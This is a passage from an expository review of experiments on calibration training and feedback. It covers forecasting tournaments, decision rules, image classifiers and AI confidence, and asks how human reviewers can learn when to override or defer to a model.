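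But they were no better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rated difficulty in advance by the ratio of the two quantities being compared, since it is easier to pick the larger city when one is ten times the size of the other. Participants got 81% of the easy half right and 58% of the hard half. If they had known which questions were which, their confidence would also have been about 23 points higher on the easy half. From the hard half to the easy half, the trained group's confidence rose on average only 30% as much as its accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group, but this difference was not significant.

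Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the level of confidence people had learned in training fit the test because the test happened to be about as hard as the training questions. On a harder or easier test, the trained group might have looked no better than anyone else. A reviewer faces the same problem whenever the mix of cases changes.

Eight experts who had studied overconfidence and knew how common it is, including the two authors, took the same test. They overcorrected, getting 75% of the questions right with an average confidence of only 68%. Their confidence did follow difficulty more closely, rising 60% as much as their accuracy on easier questions. Nobody had tested them before they took up the subject, so it is hard to say whether they learned this from the research or could always do it.

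In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) tested whether feedback about calibration or discrimination improves people's forecasts. Participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions, but did not improve discrimination. Outcome feedback, which only gives people the right answers, had very little effect, and feedback about discrimination did hardly any better. All the forecasts were about football, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain in calibration would carry over to other subjects.

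A forecaster may learn that their confident forecasts come true no more often than their hesitant ones, and still not know what distinguishes the good forecasts from the bad. An override record that gives only an overall success rate has the same limitation.

### Teaching the task instead

Stone and Opel compared giving people feedback on their calibration with teaching them about the task. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 undergraduates with no training in art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two named periods. One group then received calibration feedback, which consisted of a personal graph, a few minutes of explanation and advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The changes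 on the harder half of the slides follow, with average confidence calculated from the published accuracy and overconfidence.

| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 75% → 69% | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 75% → 90% | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 77% → 77% | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

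Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. The lecture improved accuracy and discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence. On the easier slides, it increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11, because the students' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training. They tested everyone in the same two-hour session on the same kind of slide, so they did not test for transfer.

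Students who received calibration feedback became less confident in all their answers, even on the easy slides, where they ended up slightly underconfident. A reviewer given the same feedback would probably make fewer overrides, both good and bad. The lecture would probably lead to more overrides, made with more skill but also with more misplaced certainty.

The gain in discrimination is less useful to a reviewer than it looks, because of how Stone and Opel measured it. Their index shows how well a student's probabilities separated later artworks from earlier ones. A student who is always 75% sure, and right 75% of the time, scores well on that index without having any idea which answers are wrong. In fact, if half of the works came from the later period, a student whose confidence never varied would gain about 0.04 on the index just by going from 57% right to 71% right. The lecture group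 gained 0.038. So the lecture may have taught students more about art and nothing about which of their own answers to trust. (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, like Benson and Önkal, asked people how likely their own answers were to be right, which is closer to what a reviewer has to judge.)

Some studies have found different results. Stone and Opel discuss a 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod in which personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. They suspect the improvement was an artifact, because the feedback may have led participants to use more levels of confidence, which raises the measured score even if nobody has become more discerning. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) studied stock price forecasts and found that calibration improved with every kind of feedback they tried, including simple outcome feedback. Forecasters' skill also improved when they received either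 an overall accuracy score with detailed calibration information or outcomes laid out in the format of the task. Every group received feedback, so practice could explain the improvement in calibration that they shared.

Outcome feedback can also raise or lower confidence. Stone and Opel describe one experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In another experiment, on vocabulary, people who received outcome feedback became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel suggest that the effect depends on how accurately the feedback reflects people's performance. The results of a reviewer's first few overrides are a poor measure of performance because they depend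 so much on luck.

Lichtenstein herself came to doubt that training for calibration was worthwhile. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue that even a perfectly consistent judge who doesn't learn outcomes along the way should expect to be well calibrated only when the events are independent. Suppose a loan officer approves loans to 20 orchards in one valley and gives each a 90% chance of being repaid. If a single frost ruins all the orchards, the officer's calibration graph will look terrible, although 90% may have been a sensible estimate for each loan.

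### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

The Good Judgment Project, a research group led from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, tested training on a much larger scale. It was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, funded by the research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until the question closed. The tournament's Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2 and, on yes-or-no questions, are twice as large as those above.

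Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training. The most effective version took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. In the first year, untrained forecasters who worked alone scored 0.40 in the middle weeks of a question, and trained ones scored 0.36 (lower is better). Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for four years, during which the training was revised but never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four successive years.

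Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Among forecasters who worked alone, those without training were 64.9% confident and 60.7% right, while those with training were 63.5% confident and 61.5% right. Training cut overconfidence from about four percentage points to two. Roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better forecasts. The effect showed no sign of fading during the year.

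Mellers and colleagues report that training also improved discrimination, which it had not done in the laboratory. This is probably because their training also covered the task itself. Looking up how often similar events have happened gives a forecaster a reason to assign different probabilities to different questions, which a calibration graph doesn't. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters who said they had used such comparisons were more accurate than those who gave other reasons. But forecasters chose their own methods, and good comparisons may be easier to find for easier questions. Nobody tested the parts of the training separately, so the tournament doesn't show how much the lesson on overconfidence achieved by itself.

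The questions covered elections, wars, treaties and currencies, so the training must have carried over from its own examples to many kinds of forecasts. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a similar result in a smaller study of 153 business students who made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The study was exploratory and relied on comparing students matched for similarity.

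The tournament's forecasters were well calibrated, but they were right less often when they said they were absolutely certain (84% of the time) than when they said they were 95% sure (90%). This was true both with and without training. It matters for overrides because a reviewer who spots a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model doesn't account for, feels absolutely certain.

### Practice and selection

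An override record gives reviewers continuing feedback. Forecasters in the tournament also received continuing feedback, through Brier scores updated whenever a question closed and leaderboards that ranked them against others. But Moore and colleagues found that people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Experience did little to improve accuracy either. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both had an average Brier score of 0.39 (lower is better), and in the third year the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.33.

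This is discouraging for anyone who hopes reviewers will learn just from watching their scores, but it isn't conclusive, because every forecaster received scores. Moore and colleagues suspect that the feedback helped keep the benefits of training from wearing off. Even untrained forecasters were overconfident by only four points, compared with an average of about nine in earlier research. Feedback may also help explain this difference, but the untrained forecasters were that well calibrated from the start, before feedback could have taught them much.

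Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and they treat this as a form of practice. I think "practice" is too strong a word, because nobody assigned people to update more often, and a forecaster who returns to a question a month later has a month's more news to go on. The benefit of training remained after Mellers and colleagues accounted for how often people updated and how early they started, so training did more than get people to forecast earlier and more often.

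Selection made a bigger difference than either. After the first year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters into five teams of 12. In the middle weeks of second-year questions, these "superforecasters" scored 0.19. In ordinary teams, trained forecasters scored 0.28 and untrained ones 0.32, so being in the elite group was associated with more than twice the gain from training. Some of that may come from working with other good forecasters. But if the first-year results had been mostly luck, the group should have fallen back toward the average, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that it did not in either of two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the tournament's participants, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over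 time. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all helped to predict it.

An organization might therefore gain more by using override records to decide whose overrides to trust than by showing people their records and hoping their judgment improves. But it would need a lot of data. The tournament could compare people's probabilities on the same questions, and probabilities carry more information than a tally of right and wrong. A bank with 40 overrides per officer has only such a tally, and each officer's comes from different cases.

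### The missing comparison with the model

All of this training teaches people about their own accuracy. To decide whether to override the model, a reviewer also has to know how accurate the model is on the same cases, which a calibration graph doesn't show.

Cara's graph shows that she is right 90% of the time when she says 90% and half the time when she says 50%. Here is the best she can do with three different models, each of which gets 80 of the 100 questions right:

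| Model right where Cara is 90% sure | Model right where Cara is 50% sure | Cara's best policy | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | always follow the model | 80 |
| 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | override when 90% sure | 85 |
| 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | override when 90% sure | 90 |

In the first row, the model and Cara do best on the same questions, and the model is more accurate than she is even on those. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated and discriminates well, but if she acted on it, she would get three fewer answers right. Calibration training would not show her this, because her graph is the same in all three rows.

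People may not be good at judging their relative strengths unaided, either. Forecasters in the tournament rated their own expertise on each question, using a scale that in the second year explicitly compared them with others who had answered the same question. Moore and colleagues found that these ratings were not strongly related to accuracy or calibration. On average, forecasters rated themselves below the middle of the scale, even though they were slightly overconfident in their forecasts. So people can overestimate their own accuracy and still underestimate how they compare with others.

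One tournament rule let forecasters working alone choose between skipping a question, which resembled deferring to a model, and answering it, which resembled overriding one. A forecaster who skipped received the median score of the others in the same experimental group, so answering made sense only when the forecaster expected to beat that median. In the third year, the training included advice to seek out subjects where forecasters had an advantage. But Moore and colleagues left the scores for skipped questions out of their results, so their analysis doesn't show whether people chose well. To learn when to override, Cara would need a second line on her graph showing how often the model was right at each level of her own confidence.

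## Experiments that show people how their disagreements with a model turned out

In several experiments, people judged a series of cases with help from a rule, an equation or an AI system, and then learned whether they or the aid had been right when the two disagreed. The second line missing from Cara's graph would have shown this.

### A rule that nobody could beat

The oldest of these experiments is discouraging. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) had people look at the report cards of 20 students, with three grades on each, and guess who had made the honor roll. Participants also received a rule, which was to say yes if the student had at least two A's and no otherwise, and they knew it was right 70% of the time. Some also read a warning that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot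 worse. Most people departed from the rule anyway and scored below it. According to Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants departed from the rule more when they learned the right answers as they went along.

It is easy to work out what this costs. Someone who goes against the rule in a share $q$ of cases, with no idea where it fails, can expect to be right in a share

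$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

Among participants who had the rule, those who earned ten cents for each right answer did slightly worse than those who were unpaid, even though they had more reason to try hard. The unpaid participants got 66% right, as if they had gone against the rule in one case in ten. The paid participants got 63% right, as if they had gone against it in more than one case in six.

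Feedback may have had its effect in a similar way. A rule that is right 70% of the time is wrong about roughly six students in 20, and someone who sees each error has a reason to look for a better rule. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people switch strategies after an error without realizing that they may be giving up the best one available.

In this experiment, always following the rule was the best strategy available. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) checked with Arkes and report in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* that the researchers had simulated the data so that nothing outside the rule could improve on it. In the terms of the 1,000-case example, there was no type A. People should have learned to defer to the rule, but outcome feedback taught them the opposite. Because the data gave people no good reason to override the rule, the experiment can't show whether feedback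 helps them find the overrides worth making.

Telling people outright that the rule was more accurate than personal judgment worked better. They used the rule more, and got more right, than people who were told the reverse. In their own experiment with 171 people, Neumann and colleagues showed some participants a short video on why rules predict better than people do. The video increased use of a rule and improved accuracy, but the gain in accuracy was gone a month later.

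In another of Arkes and colleagues' tasks, people guessed which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. Choosing the player whose team finished highest would have been right about 75% of the time. People who had done well on a baseball quiz used this rule less, felt more confident and got fewer answers right than people who had done badly. They presumably knew more about baseball, but they were no better at telling when the rule would fail.

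### A graph of the disagreements

*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes three experiments that tested whether people neglect such rules because they think too highly of their own judgment. Participants played a new lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors would let a terminally ill patient end his or her own life. They saw five facts about each juror: age, political party, drinking, attendance at religious services, and opinion of premarital sex. The "jurors" were real people who had answered these questions in a 1993 national survey.

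The researchers fitted a statistical equation to 286 of the survey's respondents, using the same five facts. It predicted the answers of 77% of them correctly, and 74% of the 184 other people the test cases came from. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 60% of the time, and using only the juror's opinion of premarital sex would have been right 70% of the time. Participants could click a button to see the equation's answer and its probability of being right. They knew the 77% figure and that accuracy might be slightly lower for new people.

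In Experiment 1, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then 60 more as a test. About half of them learned each juror's real answer during the first 120, and about half had the button for looking up the equation's answer. Having the button raised test accuracy from about 61% to 65%. Outcome feedback had no effect on test accuracy, and it did not reduce overconfidence during the task. Students who had received feedback looked up the equation's answer for 30% of the test jurors, compared with 43% for the others, but this difference was not significant.

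After the test, the researchers asked students who had the button how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation, reminding them that the equation must have been right the rest of the time. Students without feedback estimated 61% and those with feedback estimated 49%, but the true figure was about 25% in both groups. Feedback gave students a more modest view of their record, but it didn't make them less sure about individual jurors. Sieck and Arkes think that people form the two judgments differently. Someone looking at a single juror may have a compelling theory about how very religious nondrinkers feel about assisted suicide. That theory doesn't help them estimate a total at the end, so feedback can change the estimate more easily.

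Experiment 2 came close to testing an override record. All 148 participants had the button and received outcome feedback on the first 120 jurors. Before the 60 test jurors, some of them also saw bar graphs of how often they had been right and how confident they had been. Separate graphs covered all the jurors, those on whom the participant and the equation agreed, and those on whom they disagreed. These participants had to say whether each graph showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration.

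Separately, the researchers asked some participants to stop every 40 jurors and consider whether they had been right in at least half of their disagreements with the model. Here are the results for the test jurors, with the last column calculated from the published estimates and their average error.

| | Looked up the equation | Agreed with it | Accuracy | Thought they were right when they disagreed | Were right when they disagreed |
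| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 29% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 30% |
| Graphs only | 26% | 81% | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| Reflection only | 39% | 83% | 67% | 49% | 23% |
| Both | 48% | 86% | 68% | 46% | 25% |

The graphs had no significant effect on any measured outcome. People who had just seen how their disagreements with the model turned out still thought they had been right in nearly half of them, about 20 percentage points above the true rate.

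Many participants saw enough data to have fairly good evidence that they should depart from the equation less. If they disagreed with it on a fifth of the first 120 jurors, the same rate as in the test, each graph of disagreements covered about 24 cases. Someone with a typical record would have been right in about seven of these. A fair coin gives seven or fewer heads in 24 flips only about 3% of the time.

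Sieck and Arkes suggest that people may have dismissed the first set of jurors as unusually tricky, or ignored the graphs. The graphs' design may also have contributed. They showed a participant's accuracy beside their confidence, and the accompanying question was about overconfidence. The obvious response is to lower one's stated confidence next time, from 75% to 65% for example, while still giving the same answer. To learn anything about the equation, participants had to work out for themselves that being right in 30% of disagreements meant the equation was right in the other 70%.

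The requests to reflect were about that comparison, and they changed behavior. Participants who received them looked up the equation more often during the test, when the requests had stopped. They were also slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But they were no less overconfident and no more accurate, and their agreement with the equation did not increase significantly. They may just have become used to the equation, since the question led them to look at it often, although they didn't have to. Sieck and Arkes mention this possibility and note that this group was no less confident near the end of the first 120 jurors, whereas it should have been less confident if reflection had humbled people.

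In many of the cases where participants in these experiments departed from the equation's answer, they had never looked at it, so these were not strictly overrides. A reviewer who sees the model's answer automatically can't neglect it in this way. But participants who did look did not always follow the equation. One described using it as reassurance when it agreed with a first guess, and added, "If it was different, I went with my gut instinct."

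### Feedback that people had to remember

In Experiment 3, Sieck and Arkes made the calibration feedback harder to ignore. Seventy-five students judged 60 jurors with no equation and no outcome feedback. About half of the students then saw a graph of their average confidence and their accuracy. These students had to state both numbers from memory and say in which direction and by how much their confidence should change. They could look at the graph again, but they could not continue until every answer was right. All the students then judged 60 more jurors with the equation available.

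| | No feedback | Feedback with questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked up the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Agreed with it | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 10 | 6 |

This is the best evidence in the series that overconfidence leads people to neglect a model, since feedback about themselves alone made them consult it more. Average confidence did not fall, possibly because people who looked at the equation more often adopted the probabilities it reported, which averaged about 75%. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence from 75% to 71% and barely changed accuracy.

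But this feedback concerned only the students' own confidence, and they received it before seeing the equation. It therefore included no record of their disagreements with the equation and couldn't have taught them when to depart from it. Their gain in accuracy doesn't show that they learned this, either. The equation was usually right when they disagreed with it, so deference alone would have raised their accuracy.

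The published figures allow a rough check of whether the feedback taught students when to depart from the equation. The check assumes the equation was right about 74 of every 100 test jurors. Students without the feedback departed from it on 22 jurors and were right about 64 overall, so they made 6 good departures and 16 bad ones. Students with the feedback departed on 13 jurors and were right about 68 overall, so they made 3.5 good departures and 9.5 bad ones. Good departures fell by 42% and bad ones by 41%, almost exactly what would happen if people dropped departures at random. The equation may have done a few points better or worse on these jurors, so the check can't exclude a little learning. Still, students with the feedback were no better than the others at giving higher confidence to their right answers.

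Participants could have gained another six points by following the equation every time, so more deference was good advice for this task. The same advice would be wrong in a task where people were better than the model on some cases, and Sieck and Arkes's experiments don't show whether feedback could teach people to recognize those cases.

### Easy dots and hard dots

Liang and colleagues built such a task. Their algorithm was right 70% of the time on every kind of case, while people did far better on easy cases and far worse on hard ones. The best policy was to ignore the algorithm on easy cases and follow it on hard ones.

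The first two experiments gave students an algorithm's recommendations automatically. In one, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and in the other, 32 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Students practiced on easy images with feedback, learned that the algorithm was 70% accurate, and then judged a mix of easy and hard images without feedback. In the hard dot images, fewer dots moved together. On easy images, students were right about 89% of the time with the mammograms and 92% with the dots, and all but one student in each experiment beat the algorithm. On hard images, the recommendation raised accuracy by 13 points for the mammograms and 4 for the dots, but only to about 60%, below the 70% students would have reached by agreeing with it every time.

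So people were already selective before they saw their results on the hard images. They overruled the algorithm when it was wrong about something they could see for themselves. Their main mistake was to overrule it on hard images too.

Experiment 2 tested the effects of adding training and summaries of results. The 162 students worked with the dot images and could now request a recommendation by pressing a key and waiting one second. All of them trained on easy images, and half also trained on hard ones. After every 80 images, half of each training group received a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard images and the number of times they had asked for help. The rest took an ordinary break.

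In training, students got 53% of the hard images right, and only one did as well as the algorithm. Students whose training included hard images later asked for help on 40% of the hard images, compared with 30% for those who had trained only on easy ones. Both groups asked for help on only 8% of the easy images, so training on hard images increased reliance only where it helped.

The summaries did less. They had no overall effect on how often students asked for help, but their effect depended on training. Among students who had trained on both kinds of image, those who received summaries asked for help on 27% of all images, compared with 21% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students who had trained only on easy images, summaries reduced requests from 24% to 15%, a significant difference. Liang and colleagues suspect that these students used the summaries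 to follow their own progress on the hard images instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. This was easy to do because the summaries reported the student's accuracy but not the algorithm's.

Experiment 3 corrected this for all 65 participants. Each summary now also gave the algorithm's accuracy on the easy and hard images, and everyone trained on both kinds. Half of the participants also received a hint that they would get 70% of the hard images right by using the algorithm. After each block, the computer told this group how much better or worse they would have done by following the hint.

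Even this hint changed little. Students with the hint asked for help on 56% of the hard images and students without it on 47%, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. It was 65% with the hint and 63% without it on the hard images, and 92% and 95% on the easy ones. Students with the hint reached a target of 65% on the hard images in more blocks (4.2 out of six, compared with 3.3), but Liang and colleagues are cautious about this result. In both groups, requests for help on hard images rose during the experiment while those on easy images stayed level, so students seem to have been working out the policy for themselves.

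The results of Experiment 2 show how far they got. Each block contained equal numbers of easy and hard images:

| Policy | Easy images right | Hard images right | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always use own judgment (accuracy on hard images from training) | 95% | 53% | 74% |
| What students did | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Own judgment on easy images, algorithm on hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

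The students outperformed both the algorithm and their own unaided judgment, which Sieck and Arkes's participants never did. They achieved about half of the gain possible under the best policy. Some said they wanted to compete with the algorithm and saw its recommendations as a crutch. Others may have hoped to improve with practice.

Students who asked for help on easy images early on and saw the algorithm make mistakes did not then avoid it on the hard images, even if every recommendation they had seen in those first trials was wrong. This is encouraging, because the hot stove effect could have led them to avoid it. Liang and colleagues attribute the result to having told everyone in advance that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time, which gave students a good estimate of its long-run error rate before they saw any mistakes.

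Still, the task made it unusually easy to learn when to trust oneself over the algorithm. Anyone can see whether the dots are moving together, and the researchers told people how accurate the algorithm was. From Experiment 2 on, they also told people that it did equally well on easy and hard images. A real reviewer has to find out how accurate the model is on each type of case, and the model may do best on the same cases as the reviewer.

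### An answer after every picture

People came closer to the best possible result in a task where they could check a model's answer for themselves. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. An image classifier helped with 192 of the photographs, and people judged the other 64 alone. Green shading marked the categories the classifier rated as likely, with darker shades for higher confidence. After every photograph, the computer showed the right answer alongside the classifier's shading, so people could see whether they or the classifier had been right.

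Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. The first was less accurate than people working alone, the second about as accurate, and the third more accurate. People improved with all three. Always following the weakest classifier would have made them less accurate than working alone, so they can't have improved just by deferring to it.

The researchers compared these results with an upper limit, which counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right. Reaching that limit would require always knowing when to override the classifier, and people came close to it with every classifier. They also did far better than the classifier on photographs where their own confidence was low, where a tired reviewer might be expected to accept the machine's suggestion.

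Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations: people are expert at recognizing everyday objects and know when they can't make one out; having to report their confidence made them think about it; and feedback after each photograph let them learn how accurate the classifier was and what its shades of green meant. There is probably a fourth, which is that someone who can't identify a gray blur may see the clock in it as soon as the classifier suggests "clock". Because they can check the suggestion against the picture, it helps them even if they have learned nothing about the classifier, but nobody can check a prediction about a juror or a borrower that way.

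It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to feedback, because everyone received it. The researchers report average performance, not how it changed over the 256 photographs, so participants may have been nearly as good at the start. Participants also had to identify four out of five distorted photographs correctly to get into the experiment. RSR and RAIR can't be calculated, because the classifier's answer appeared with each photograph and nobody gave an answer before seeing it.

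### Learning what a model's confidence means

A later experiment, reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), did measure learning from one case to the next. In it, 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of colored dots, and an AI then stated which color had the most dots and how confident it was, from 0% to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, and the AI was right in half of the trials, so its confidence was the only useful clue.

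For some participants, the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. For others, it was systematically too high, too low, or reversed (the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low). The table gives the share of correct judgments in the first and last ten trials.

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
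| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the group with the overconfident AI, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. In the standard group, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. These people learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since a general change in trust would have moved both rates in the same direction.

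Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short model. If the AI states a confidence $c$, the participant believes it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. After each answer, set $g$ to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person then adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprised they are:

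$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set how large a step the person takes, and they can differ after right and wrong answers. For example, a typical participant with the overconfident AI starts with $b = 0.62$ and has an $\alpha_b$ of 0.46 after a wrong answer. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the second term of the first equation is zero, and the participant gives the AI a 65% chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, $b$ falls by 0.46 × 0.65, or 0.30, and the next time it reports 50%, the participant gives it a 58% chance.

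These steps add up over 50 trials. At the average fitted values, a participant with the overconfident AI who saw a stated confidence of 60% would have given the AI about a 70% chance of being right on the first trial and about a 32% chance on the last. This change was in the right direction, but the final estimate was still too high, because this AI was hardly ever right when its stated confidence was 60%.

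The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In their last 20 trials, 44% of the people given it were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who succeeded learned to read the scale backwards, while the others ended up more or less ignoring it. People can evidently learn how exaggerated a signal is more easily than they can learn that it is reversed. A reviewer whose strongest hunches are the least reliable might have the same difficulty learning this from their override record.

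Unlike reviewers, participants in the experiment had no judgment of their own to compare with the AI's, so they could learn when the AI was right but not when they themselves were. The AI's confidence was also a far clearer signal than most, since someone who interpreted it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

### What the successes have in common

In the experiments with dots and photographs, people could recognize the type of case before they answered by whether the dots moved together, how clear the photograph was, or the AI's stated confidence on the screen. Participants also judged many cases, and when they received answers, they got them immediately and could see clearly who had been right.

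Of these features, the visible types probably matter most. Sieck and Arkes's participants learned almost nothing from 120 answers, which were just as quick and certain as Li and Steyvers's and more than twice as many. They had little sign of when they knew better than the equation, because it already used all five facts they could see about each juror, and their confidence was only 3 to 7 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The honor-roll task had no such sign. These experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

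When people can't tell when a model is wrong, feedback may teach them how much to trust it in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with AI assistants that argued for true or false claims and differed in how helpful they had been. When participants received feedback after each conversation, their reliance on an assistant gradually came to depend on how helpful it was. In a second experiment without feedback, their reliance didn't change. But in both experiments, the assistants were as persuasive on the final trials when arguing for a false claim as for a true one.

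Feedback seems to help more when people also have some way to check the model's answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) compares earlier experiments by whether the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone, which people can't achieve by always deferring to the AI. When people received the AI's explanations but no outcome feedback, the pair did worse than its better member by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by an average of 0.3, but the uncertainty around that average included zero. There were only 24 such results, compared with 148 for explanations alone, and they came from different tasks. The paper cites a survey of 124 studies, only six of which included feedback.

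Quick feedback is also rarer at work than in the laboratory. Li and Steyvers's participants typically finished the experiment, which gave feedback on 50 answers, in about nine minutes. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether one borrower repays. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say the effect of such delays still needs testing.

People who find out who was right in a disagreement might revise their opinion of the model, of themselves, or of both. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which people judged from images whether someone was over 21, gave no feedback and found no overall learning. It proposes to separate these possibilities by telling some people the right answer, others how accurate the AI is, and others how accurate both they and the AI are. Sieck and Arkes's graphs came closest to this last kind of feedback, but people in their task knew little that wasn't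 already in the equation.

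## Experiments that correct people's self-confidence before they receive AI advice

Reviewers who overrate their own judgment will override a model too often, and those who underrate it will defer too often. Several researchers have tried to correct people's self-confidence before they see the model's advice, as Sieck and Arkes did in their last experiment. A successful correction should reduce both errors, but reviewers also need metaknowledge, which means knowing which cases they can judge well.

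### Which cases to hand over

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested how well people use such knowledge when they can pass a case to an AI. They used 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, each with ten possible labels. An image classifier labeled 77% correctly, and 149 people working alone averaged 71.7%. Another 154 people could either label a photograph or hand it to the classifier without seeing its answer. They knew the classifier's accuracy but received no feedback on its performance or their own. They averaged 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people working alone and was worse than the classifier.

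The reverse arrangement did much better. The classifier passed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 71.7%, the human average. The researchers simulated this by pairing the classifier with each of 146 people who had labeled all the photographs. These pairs averaged 87.0% accuracy, and only three did worse than the classifier alone. The best possible division of the work would have reached 89.9%. This implies that people would have gained by keeping about 13 photographs in 100, where only the person was right, and by handing over about 18, where only the classifier was right.

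A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people were just reluctant to use the classifier. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could hand over photographs as they liked, a second was advised to hand over everything they rated below 4, and the computer did this automatically for a third. The share handed over rose from 13% in the first group to about 34% in the other two, so people were willing to follow the advice. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. On the 41 hardest photographs, people's certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the photograph was. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people delegated badly because they lacked metaknowledge (knowledge of what they do and don't know).

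People did have some sense of when they were right, though. When those in the first group classified a photograph themselves instead of handing it over, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty, then 52%, 68% and 87% at the highest. Handing over a random third of the photographs would have raised a typical person's accuracy from 71.7% to only about 73.5%, so the automatic rule made some use of this self-knowledge. Part of the difficulty was that the classifier tended to get the same photographs wrong as people did. It was right on about 64% of the photographs that people got wrong, compared with 77% overall, so handing over a doubtful case often replaced one wrong answer with another.

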